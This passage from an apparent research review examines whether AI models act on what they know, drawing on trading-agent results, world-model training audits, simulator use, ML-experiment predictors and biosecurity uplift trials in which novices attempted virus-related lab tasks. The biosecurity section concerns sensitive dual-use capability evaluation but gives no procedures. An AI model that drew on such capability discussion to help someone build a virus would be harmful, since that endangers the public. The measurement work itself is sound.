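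None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of daily returns is only enough to detect an alpha of about 14% a year or more. The average alpha across the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced each stock that an agent bought or sold with a random one from the same sector. Compared with these random choices, the agents' real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, close to the 50th expected with no skill.

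Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. A trader who knew that much about future prices could have made a lot of money, but in runs with real names and dates, the model showed no sign of picking stocks better and mostly just held more stock.

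This resembles a knowing-doing gap, but the problem arose before the model chose a trade. In a separate test, Wang asked it to forecast the next 20 days from the same data with and without company names, and the names did not improve its forecasts. The model could recall the movements when asked about the past, but it did not use those memories when asked to forecast the same movements.

The agents followed instructions well. A rule to keep 30% of the account in cash when the market looked risky cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. They timed the market poorly on their own. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% after most of the rebound. A simple rule that follows price trends made more money than any of the agents in 2020 and 2026.

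These were small and mid-size models without tools, trading some of the most closely watched stocks in the world. The results may not apply to the strongest models, or to smaller companies that fewer people follow. But they are a reason to doubt impressive results from less careful tests. Wang found that a simple rule for trading on headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date, which let the rule trade at the day's closing price on news published that evening. The rule lost 0.07% per trade when it could trade only after the news was published.

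### Profits without power over events

Some AI forecasters may well be making money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (July 2026) relayed a founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder's system was reportedly beating the stock market by 25%, and Alexander believes both founders.

In a fair game, the chance of multiplying a stake by 57,000 is at most 1 in 57,000, so any particular trader is unlikely to do it by luck. But among a very large number of traders, a few would, and those are the traders who speak at conferences. Audited records of every account that such a company runs would be much better evidence than their stories.

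Even a real and lasting profit would show only that a system's forecasts contain information other traders lack and that it can bet on them sensibly. If its competitors improved, its profits could fall even though it had become no worse at forecasting or trading.

A model can also profit without influencing the events it bets on. A model that bets on New York's temperature can't change the weather, and the positions in Prediction Arena were too small to affect even the prices. The model controls its bets and, to some extent, its account balance. In a simulated shop, by contrast, an order the agent places today changes what it can sell next month.

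Forecasts and trades can sometimes influence events. A large trader can move prices, and a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of feedback as an unsolved problem. But in the trading tests above, the events would have turned out the same without the models' bets.

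An agent trying to change an outcome needs conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of what will happen if it takes one action or another. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still have to test in AI forecasters, with questions such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are hard to score because only one election result happens. In a game or simulation, researchers can try both actions and train a model on the results.

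## Training models to predict, then testing whether they act better

If better predictions lead to better actions, a model that learns to predict the effects of its actions should complete more tasks. Several groups tested this in 2026 using reinforcement learning, which had made small models explore more in bandit problems. Their agents usually improved, but it is harder to show that the predictions were the reason.

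### Rewarding a correct prediction

In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The model reads the task, the recent history and an action such as "go to sidetable 1". It then predicts what the game will display, such as a message that the player has arrived at the table and sees a mug, a pepper shaker and a tomato.

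The prediction doesn't have to match the game's wording. A separate model turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the reward depends on how similar the two lists are. If $\hat{o}$ is the predicted observation, $o$ the real one and $E$ the embedding,

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos\big(E(\hat{o}), E(o)\big) > 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

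(The threshold of 0.8 comes from a later version by Che and colleagues.) The model writes several predictions for the same situation, and the training compares each one's reward with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of eight predictions earn the reward, they get $A = 1$ and the others get $A = -1$. Training makes the model more likely to write text with a positive $A$ and less likely to write text with a negative one. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

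This prediction training never rewards the model for completing a task, yet the model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 13.0% to 32.6%. Rewarding task success directly brought it to 81.0%, and using prediction training first brought it to 87.9%. On customer-service tasks, with a newer model, prediction training alone raised the success rate from 31.9% to 38.8%, about as well as rewarding success did (38.0%).

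The training method mattered a great deal. When Yu and colleagues used the same data to train the ALFWorld model to reproduce the game's text word for word, its success rate fell to 2.8%. Training on correct information about the environment was evidently not enough to make the model a better agent.

### True observations, wrong observations and coin flips

In September 2026, Che and colleagues published an audit of this kind of training. They compared the untrained model with three copies trained on the same 20,000 examples, with the same prompts and number of training steps but different rewards. They rewarded the first copy for predicting the true next observation. For the second, they shuffled the observations among the examples, so the copy might open a microwave and be rewarded for predicting that it would arrive at a side table. They rewarded the third by coin flip, regardless of what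 it wrote.

The researchers then had each model play ALFWorld with a list of permitted actions at every step:

| Training | Predictions correct | pass@1 | pass@64 | Steps where the game carried out no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 63.28% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 19.35% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.27% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 19.50% |

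The model with mismatched targets predicted far worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks on a single attempt. Its share of the gain that true targets produced, and the share for coin flips, were

$$\frac{34.55 - 11.48}{37.30 - 11.48} \approx 0.89 \qquad\qquad \frac{30.41 - 11.48}{37.30 - 11.48} \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three-quarters of the gain appeared even when the reward contained no information about the environment. Mismatched targets added some more, perhaps because they still reward text that resembles the game's output. Matching each action to its real result added only the last tenth, approximately.

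Training on coin flips also raised prediction accuracy, to within about 4 points of training on true targets. Because those two models predict almost equally well, comparing them alone would be weaker evidence than including the mismatched targets, which separate prediction from action.

True targets made the model more reliable, adding 2.75 points to pass@1 compared with mismatched targets and 6.89 compared with coin flips. But the advantage over mismatched targets disappeared once the models had eight attempts per task, and with 64 attempts the coin-flip model solved the most tasks. True targets seem to have helped the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes solve.

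Even the 2.75 points are uncertain, because the published confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. Another control suggests that this variation could matter. The researchers scored predictions against the true targets, then shuffled the scores within each group of eight, so that the reward no longer favored better predictions. The model trained this way had a pass@64 of 71.53%, nearly 16 points below the coin-flip model's, although neither model's reward could teach it which predictions were right.

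### What the training changed

The last column of the table suggests that much of the improvement came from making fewer basic errors. The untrained model made so many that it could improve a lot just by giving valid commands and repeating itself less. It gave a command that the game didn't carry out on 63% of its steps, usually because the command was malformed or impossible at that moment. All three kinds of training cut this to below 20%. They also cut the share of steps that the model spent repeating itself from 25% to between 2% and 3%. The trained models wrote longer reasoning and weighed alternative actions somewhat more often.

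It is less clear why coin flips would do this. A random reward is as likely to discourage a given answer as to encourage it, so on average it does not push the model in any particular direction. The training also included a small bonus for varied output, which may have made the model less repetitive, but Che and colleagues did not isolate its effect. They note that uninformative rewards have also raised scores in research on reasoning.

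In one of the audit's examples, an agent succeeds despite a bad prediction. The model with mismatched targets had to heat an apple and was holding it in front of an open microwave. It predicted that the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't inside, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway, which heated the apple. A wrong prediction does little harm in this game, because the agent sees the result at once and can try something else.

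The results show that the model could become a much better agent without getting better at stating predictions. The audit doesn't show that it had forgotten how microwaves work. The researchers measured prediction accuracy with the same prompt they had used in training, so the model may have learned to answer that prompt with typical game text while keeping its general knowledge for other uses.

### When the list of actions is gone

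Without the list of permitted actions, the model has to write a valid command from scratch. One might expect knowledge of the environment to matter more here, but true targets did worst of the three:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Steps where the game carried out no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 1.09% | 98.38% |
| True targets | 8.95% | 52.92% | 65.32% |
| Mismatched targets | 14.52% | 70.80% | 49.61% |
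| Coin-flip rewards | 14.34% | 74.09% | 55.73% |

The untrained model failed to give a usable command on 98% of its steps, so this version largely tests whether a model can learn to write commands in the right form. The model with true targets learned this less well, and Che and colleagues don't establish why.

The researchers repeated the comparison in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. True targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy there, from 36.67% to 71.67%, but pass@1 rose only from 0.73% to 1.65%, compared with 1.25% with coin flips. Nearly every attempt failed, so it is hard to tell how much the extra knowledge helped. On ALFWorld, they also tried a different training method, in which the model imitates a teacher that has seen the next observation. Showing the teacher the wrong observation lowered pass@1 only from 29.29% to 26.69%.

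On 201 web-browsing tasks, coin-flip training raised the number that a similar model solved within 64 attempts from 70 to 80, a gain of 10 (95% interval 1 to 19). The experiment didn't include training on true targets, so it can't show what correct predictions would have added.

These results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models from 2024 and, for the main comparison, two text games, so other settings may differ. Che and colleagues cite *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), a controlled study of Rubik's cubes. In that study, training a model to predict the cube's state made that state easier to read from the model's internal activity, and the models where it was easiest to read gained the most from later reinforcement learning.

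### Better predictions in a stronger model

The most impressive results in favor of prediction training come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how terminals, search engines, code repositories and other software would respond to an agent. This training alone raised the model's scores on all seven agent benchmarks tested. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. Some of the largest gains were on kinds of tasks absent from the training.

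The model also predicted better while it worked. The researchers identified explicit predictions in its reasoning on Terminal-Bench and checked each one against what happened next. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed. The model kept adjusting the routing until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients.

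The team takes the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better scores. But the experiment compares one model before and after training, without mismatched targets or random rewards as controls, so it has the weakness the audit exposed. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of moments, since each version of the model chose when to make a prediction. The team cites a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, but the theorem doesn't imply that training agents on prediction improves them.

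The audit's main explanation is less plausible here, though. The model could already solve 64% of real software problems, so it had much less to gain from learning to give valid commands. Repeating the experiment with mismatched targets would show how much of the improvement depends on correct predictions.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* has a better comparison, though for a different use of prediction. An agent practiced in an environment simulated by a world model, and only the simulating model varied. On QwenClawBench, a test of everyday digital chores, the agent scored 47.9 before practice, 47.8 after practicing with a general-purpose model as the simulator, and 55.0 after practicing with a specialized one. The agent improved only with the better simulator, although the two simulators may also have differed in how difficult they made the practice.

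Even here, realism explained only part of the gains. Agents that use software tools barely improved with a plain simulation. The gains came when the team instructed the simulator to return errors and incomplete results, which forced the agents to check and try again. Search agents practiced in fictional worlds with invented facts and web pages, and their score on real searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3. Agents that practiced with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same number of training steps. Although the invented facts were useless outside the simulation, the agents had also learned to open a page to get the full answer, which remained useful in real searches.

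### Agents that can look ahead and don't benefit

An agent can consult a simulator instead of predicting outcomes itself. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment. At each step, the agent could try an action in the copy and see the result, or act in the environment itself. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

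Perfect foresight made six of the nine models worse on average, left one unchanged and slightly helped two. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Tasks where it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |

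Some agents rarely used the simulator to look ahead, and those that did often performed no better. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task, and its performance fell the most. Qian and colleagues found that some agents kept replanning without making progress, misread the simulated result, or tested only the plan they already favored. Performance fell further when the researchers required agents to simulate before acting.

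The procedure may exaggerate the harm. As described, a simulated action uses up a step like a real one, so an agent that looks ahead has fewer real moves within the step limit. Some of the loss may come from running out of steps, especially when simulation is compulsory. Agents that consulted the simulator more often also failed more often, but a hard task would cause both.

The paper's most striking figure, that some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, comes from questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator that sometimes produced misleading pictures. Ignoring it may have been sensible. The models tested are also well behind current ones. Still, GPT-5's score on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89% when it had the simulator, so the tool could be useful, but most of these models lacked a good policy for using it.

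### Choosing which experiment to run

That problem is easier to avoid if ordinary code controls when the predictions are used. Agents that do machine-learning research write a program, run it, check the score and revise the program. A single run can take hours, so even a rough forecast of the result is useful if it takes only seconds.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, showed models pairs of programs for the same task and asked which would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time over 18,438 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and always choosing the more complicated program gave 50.8%. Actually running both programs on practice data identified the eventual winner only 72.2% of the time, so the model got about half of the improvement over guessing that a real run provides:

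$$\frac{61.5 - 50}{72.2 - 50} \approx 0.52$$

The researchers then built an agent that proposes ten programs at a time and runs only the one it picks using these comparisons. On five tasks, it reached its best result about six times faster than an agent without predictions and beat 6% more of the human competitors on average. To be useful here, the predictions only had to be better than choosing an untested program at random. A forecaster this weak would probably lose money on a prediction market, where prices already reflect what other traders know.

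In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records of about 500,000 program runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and scores. It was right for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general model they tried. They then added it to an agent that competes in 17 past machine-learning contests. The agent wrote four programs at each step, and a fixed procedure used the predictions to choose or build the one to run. Without predictions, the agent's average result was better than 45.4% of human entries. With predictions, it was better than 47.1% to 52.1%, depending on which of five procedures was used, although the smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance.

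A second experiment isolates the predictions better. The researchers started from the same 150 points in the agents' work and ran three of the procedures with and without the predicted output:

| Procedure | Code only | Code and predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Compare programs in pairs and keep the winner | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| Revise one program several times | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| Combine the programs into a new one | 14.0 | 20.6 |

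Each score is again the percentage of human entries that the program beat, and a program that doesn't work scores zero. This comparison is closer to the audit's design because the starting points are the same and only the information differs. Adding a version with mismatched output would strengthen it further.

How the agent uses the predictions matters here too. Always running the program with the best predicted score can discard a good program that the predictor has misjudged. One procedure therefore borrows the idea behind UCB, the rule for trying uncertain slot machines, and gives each program the score

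$$v + \beta u$$

where $v$ is the predicted improvement relative to a reference score, $u$ is the predictor's uncertainty about how the run will end, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that uncertainty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. A program with a predicted gain of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.045, while one with no predicted gain and an uncertainty of 0.40 scores 0.20, so the agent runs the uncertain one. In a direct comparison, the agent beat 45.4% of human entries with such a bonus and 38.6% without it.

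The agent can also use the predictor's uncertainty to decide when to skip a run. In another version, the agent mostly relied on confident predictions and ran the program when the predictor was unsure. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40% without a clear loss of quality.

These results depend on the predictor's training, which included earlier programs for all 17 contests. On three contests that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. An agent facing a new kind of problem would have less accurate predictions.

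### Side effects nobody reports

In the household game and the machine-learning contests, an agent soon sees the results of its actions, but office software often hides them. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. The test includes more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows that the agents can't see.

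In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee with the right security clearance for both. The employee now has more than three items, which causes a workflow to lower their clearance by one level. This triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent receives only messages that its own commands succeeded, so it does not detect the problem.

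Agents don't foresee the side effects of their actions, so they break rules they were trying to follow. Gupta and colleagues call this "dynamics blindness". When the researchers showed agents a log of every change in the database, success rates rose by as much as seven times.

The log lists changes only after they have happened, so it mainly helps with state estimation and doesn't test prediction directly. It's also unclear whether the agents should have done better without it, because nobody had told them what the workflows did, and even a perfect reasoner can't deduce an arbitrary company rule the first time it applies. A fair reference policy would have to learn the rules by checking records after each action. But the agents' failure came from a lack of knowledge rather than a knowing-doing gap, and an agent that had learned to predict the workflows could prevent the damage.

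Current models are poor at predicting simulated worlds from general knowledge. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on predicting every change in small simulated worlds, scoring their answers from 0 to 1 and penalizing missed and invented changes. The better models scored between 0.56 and 0.72 when given the exact rules, but no model scored above 0.15 when given only rough descriptions of the rules. Models could often tell which rule would apply but not what values it would produce.

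Feedback made up for much of this. Without it, the average score under rough descriptions fell from 0.27 at the start of a run to 0.04 at the end. When models could act and see the true result after each action, the score stayed around 0.4. An agent can manage with weak predictions if its mistakes show up quickly. But in a biology laboratory, a mistake may not show up until the cells fail to grow days later.

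## Biology knowledge and results in a real laboratory

A model playing a game or trading on a market chooses its own actions, but in a biology laboratory it usually advises a person who does the work. That person has to notice a problem, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, judge whether the answer is right and carry out the advice by hand. A model that could answer correctly may still be no help if nobody asks the right question. The person's skill therefore affects the results much as the harness affects an agent's results.

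### Tests written for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical work with viruses, especially about why an experiment went wrong. Some include images, and a model has to select every correct answer from a list. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

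In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that runs it. Experts' individual scores are less precise because experts often answer only some of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% that summer, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Progress may have slowed since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its biology tests rather than a large jump.

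Test questions present the relevant facts neatly, but everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. Tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss this ambiguity, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

Novices can use much of a model's knowledge on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices who could only search the internet. According to Scale Labs, which helped run the study, novices with models also beat trained experts on several tests. But models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices did not make full use of the models. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, although each took several.

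Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills and intuitions that are hard to write down or teach. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that some of these skills are much harder to learn than others. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They point out that US colleges award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related fields a year. This shows that many people can learn basic laboratory skills, but students have teachers to help them, unlike someone working alone with a chatbot.

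### Eight weeks with and without models

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions turned off.

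All participants had four hours of training in how to use models. Over the next eight weeks, they worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks resemble parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project, so completing the core tasks did not show that someone could do the whole job independently.

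Among people with models, 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) among those without. If models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

Most forecasters had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known:

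| Group | Forecast without models | Forecast with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These are median forecasts. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices the most.

### Nine finishers are too few

The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that models have no effect, because only nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

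The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for many more finishers, assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They later calculated how likely the trial was to detect smaller effects, given how few people finished. Suppose that models really double the odds of success. Without models, 5 people finished and 71 did not, so the success rate with models would be

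$$\frac{2 \times 5/71}{1 + 2 \times 5/71} \approx 12.3\%$$

If models nearly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would detect a significant difference only about 36% of the time. If they tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, it would detect one 73% of the time. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

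More people finished the individual tasks, and the group with models did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on this task. These results suggest a real benefit, but comparing several tasks makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance.

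Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which lets the results on each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, even though fewer people with models than without them finished, because the estimate also draws on their better results elsewhere.

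The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. The best guess from all the results is a modest benefit. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

### More progress, but often with the wrong pieces

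Counting only the people who finished leaves out partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. The 22 comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Still, people who get further in eight weeks might also be more likely to finish with more time.

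The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. The models could give participants usable instructions for growing cells, but for this task they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but chose the right ones about as often.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined this task more closely, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

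But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. The notebooks showed what people had used in their last attempt:

| Outcome for the 77 people with models | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Their success rate in the laboratory was almost twice as high as the original count implied:

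$$\frac{12}{56} \approx 21\% \qquad\qquad \frac{12}{29} \approx 41\%$$

Poor manual skill can't explain all the failures, because 31 people failed to choose a workable plan, while 17 had one and failed to carry it out. With a correct plan, fewer than 41% of those 31 might have succeeded, since people who planned well may also have been better at the laboratory work.

The notebooks don't show whether each wrong choice came from the model's advice or from the participant. The conversations show that wrong advice was common, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly written questions than 2026 models do. When a model gave the wrong answer, there was no knowing-doing gap, because the model lacked the right knowledge. A high score on general virology questions did not guarantee that it could solve this problem.

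### What participants found helpful

Participants with models used them more often than any single website, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may be better than text for teaching skills such as judging the health of cells.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to find them less helpful, while the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration. The people with models may have become disappointed as they encountered more wrong answers, which a novice may notice only after an experiment fails.

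Some people may not have used the models well. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify a problem. But neither the number of images uploaded nor the amount of use predicted who succeeded at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that using models more wouldn't help, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

METR notes that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. Practiced users might have achieved more with the same models. The results also suggest that tacit knowledge may not be a single barrier. More than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but very few completed all three core tasks.

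### Newer models and more skilled users

Most of the models in the trial, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, are now about a year and a half old. Participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five days.

No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they had identified, so a repeat might well find a larger benefit. But better advice would help the people who had a workable plan and failed to carry it out only if it also helped them with the laboratory work. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

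Models may help experienced scientists more, because these scientists can recognize a bad suggestion and test a good one properly. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's changes made one laboratory method 79 times as efficient. The result shows that a model can contribute a valuable idea, but not how often it does so or how much scientists would have improved the method without it. A randomized trial with skilled users could answer those questions, though METR expects such trials to be much harder to run.

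Another approach tests the model's decisions without relying on a novice to ask the right questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents records from real laboratories up to the moment of a decision and asked them to choose the next step. It then compared each answer with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

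The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They did better with a one-sentence hint, which Reilly and colleagues take as a sign that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. This resembles a gap between knowing and doing, but a hint can also solve the hardest part of the task by showing the agent which evidence matters. The test has only 20 tasks, each agent tried each task once, and answers are scored against the laboratory's actual decision, which isn't necessarily the best one.

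*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of prediction and one of action. In the first, OpenAI asks the model for the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results. In the second, Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete on its own. Because the two tests use different tasks, they can't show whether the model acts on its own predictions.

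Automated laboratories could make the user's manual skill less important. In AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Someone must still have these skills, though it may not need to be the person who requests the experiment.

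## How well knowledge scores predict agent scores across models

Models outscored virologists on written questions but gave novices at most a modest benefit in the laboratory. That comparison covered one kind of work and a handful of models. Many models now have scores on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can also check whether models that score higher on knowledge tests generally score higher as agents.

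Two questions are easy to confuse here: whether models that know more act better than models that know less, and whether any one model acts as well as it knows. Suppose testers ask eight imaginary models to name the right action in a set of situations, then let them act in the same situations:

| Model | Named the right action | Took the right action | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60% | 21% | 39 |
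| L | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| M | 80% | 41% | 39 |
| N | 90% | 49% | 41 |
| W | 70% | 72% | −2 |
| X | 71% | 70% | 1 |
| Y | 72% | 73% | −1 |
| Z | 73% | 71% | 2 |

Among K, L, M and N, the correlation between knowledge and agent scores is 0.997, yet each model names the right action about 40 points more often than it takes that action. Among W, X, Y and Z, the correlation is zero, although each model's two scores are within 2 points of each other. Correlation depends only on whether the scores rise together across models, so it would stay the same if every model lost another 10 points as an agent.

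Knowledge tests and agent tests contain different tasks, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure the gap between what a model can predict and what it can bring about. If a model scores 90% on a science exam and 50% on software problems, the software problems may have been harder than the exam questions.

### One general factor and some "Claudiness"

Epoch AI used principal component analysis to find out how many separate dimensions its benchmark scores contain. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model:

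$$c_m = \sum_j w_j x_{mj}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

Here $x_{mj}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. The method then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

If two benchmarks have equal variance and a correlation of $r$, the first principal component weights them equally and captures $(1+r)/2$ of the variance. The second is the difference between the two scores and captures the remaining $(1-r)/2$. If $r$ is 0.73, these shares are 86.5% and 13.5%. The first component measures how good a model is overall, and the second measures which of the two benchmarks suits it better.

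In Epoch's data, the first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, at 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), 0.27 for the BALROG games and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. So models that did well on science questions also tended to do well as agents.

The second component had weights in both directions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
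|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high score on this component is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its overall level. Claude models had the five highest scores and OpenAI models, including GPT-5, had the five lowest, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

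Principal component analysis will find a second component even in random numbers, because some weighted sum always fits the chance patterns. Epoch compared its components with those from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

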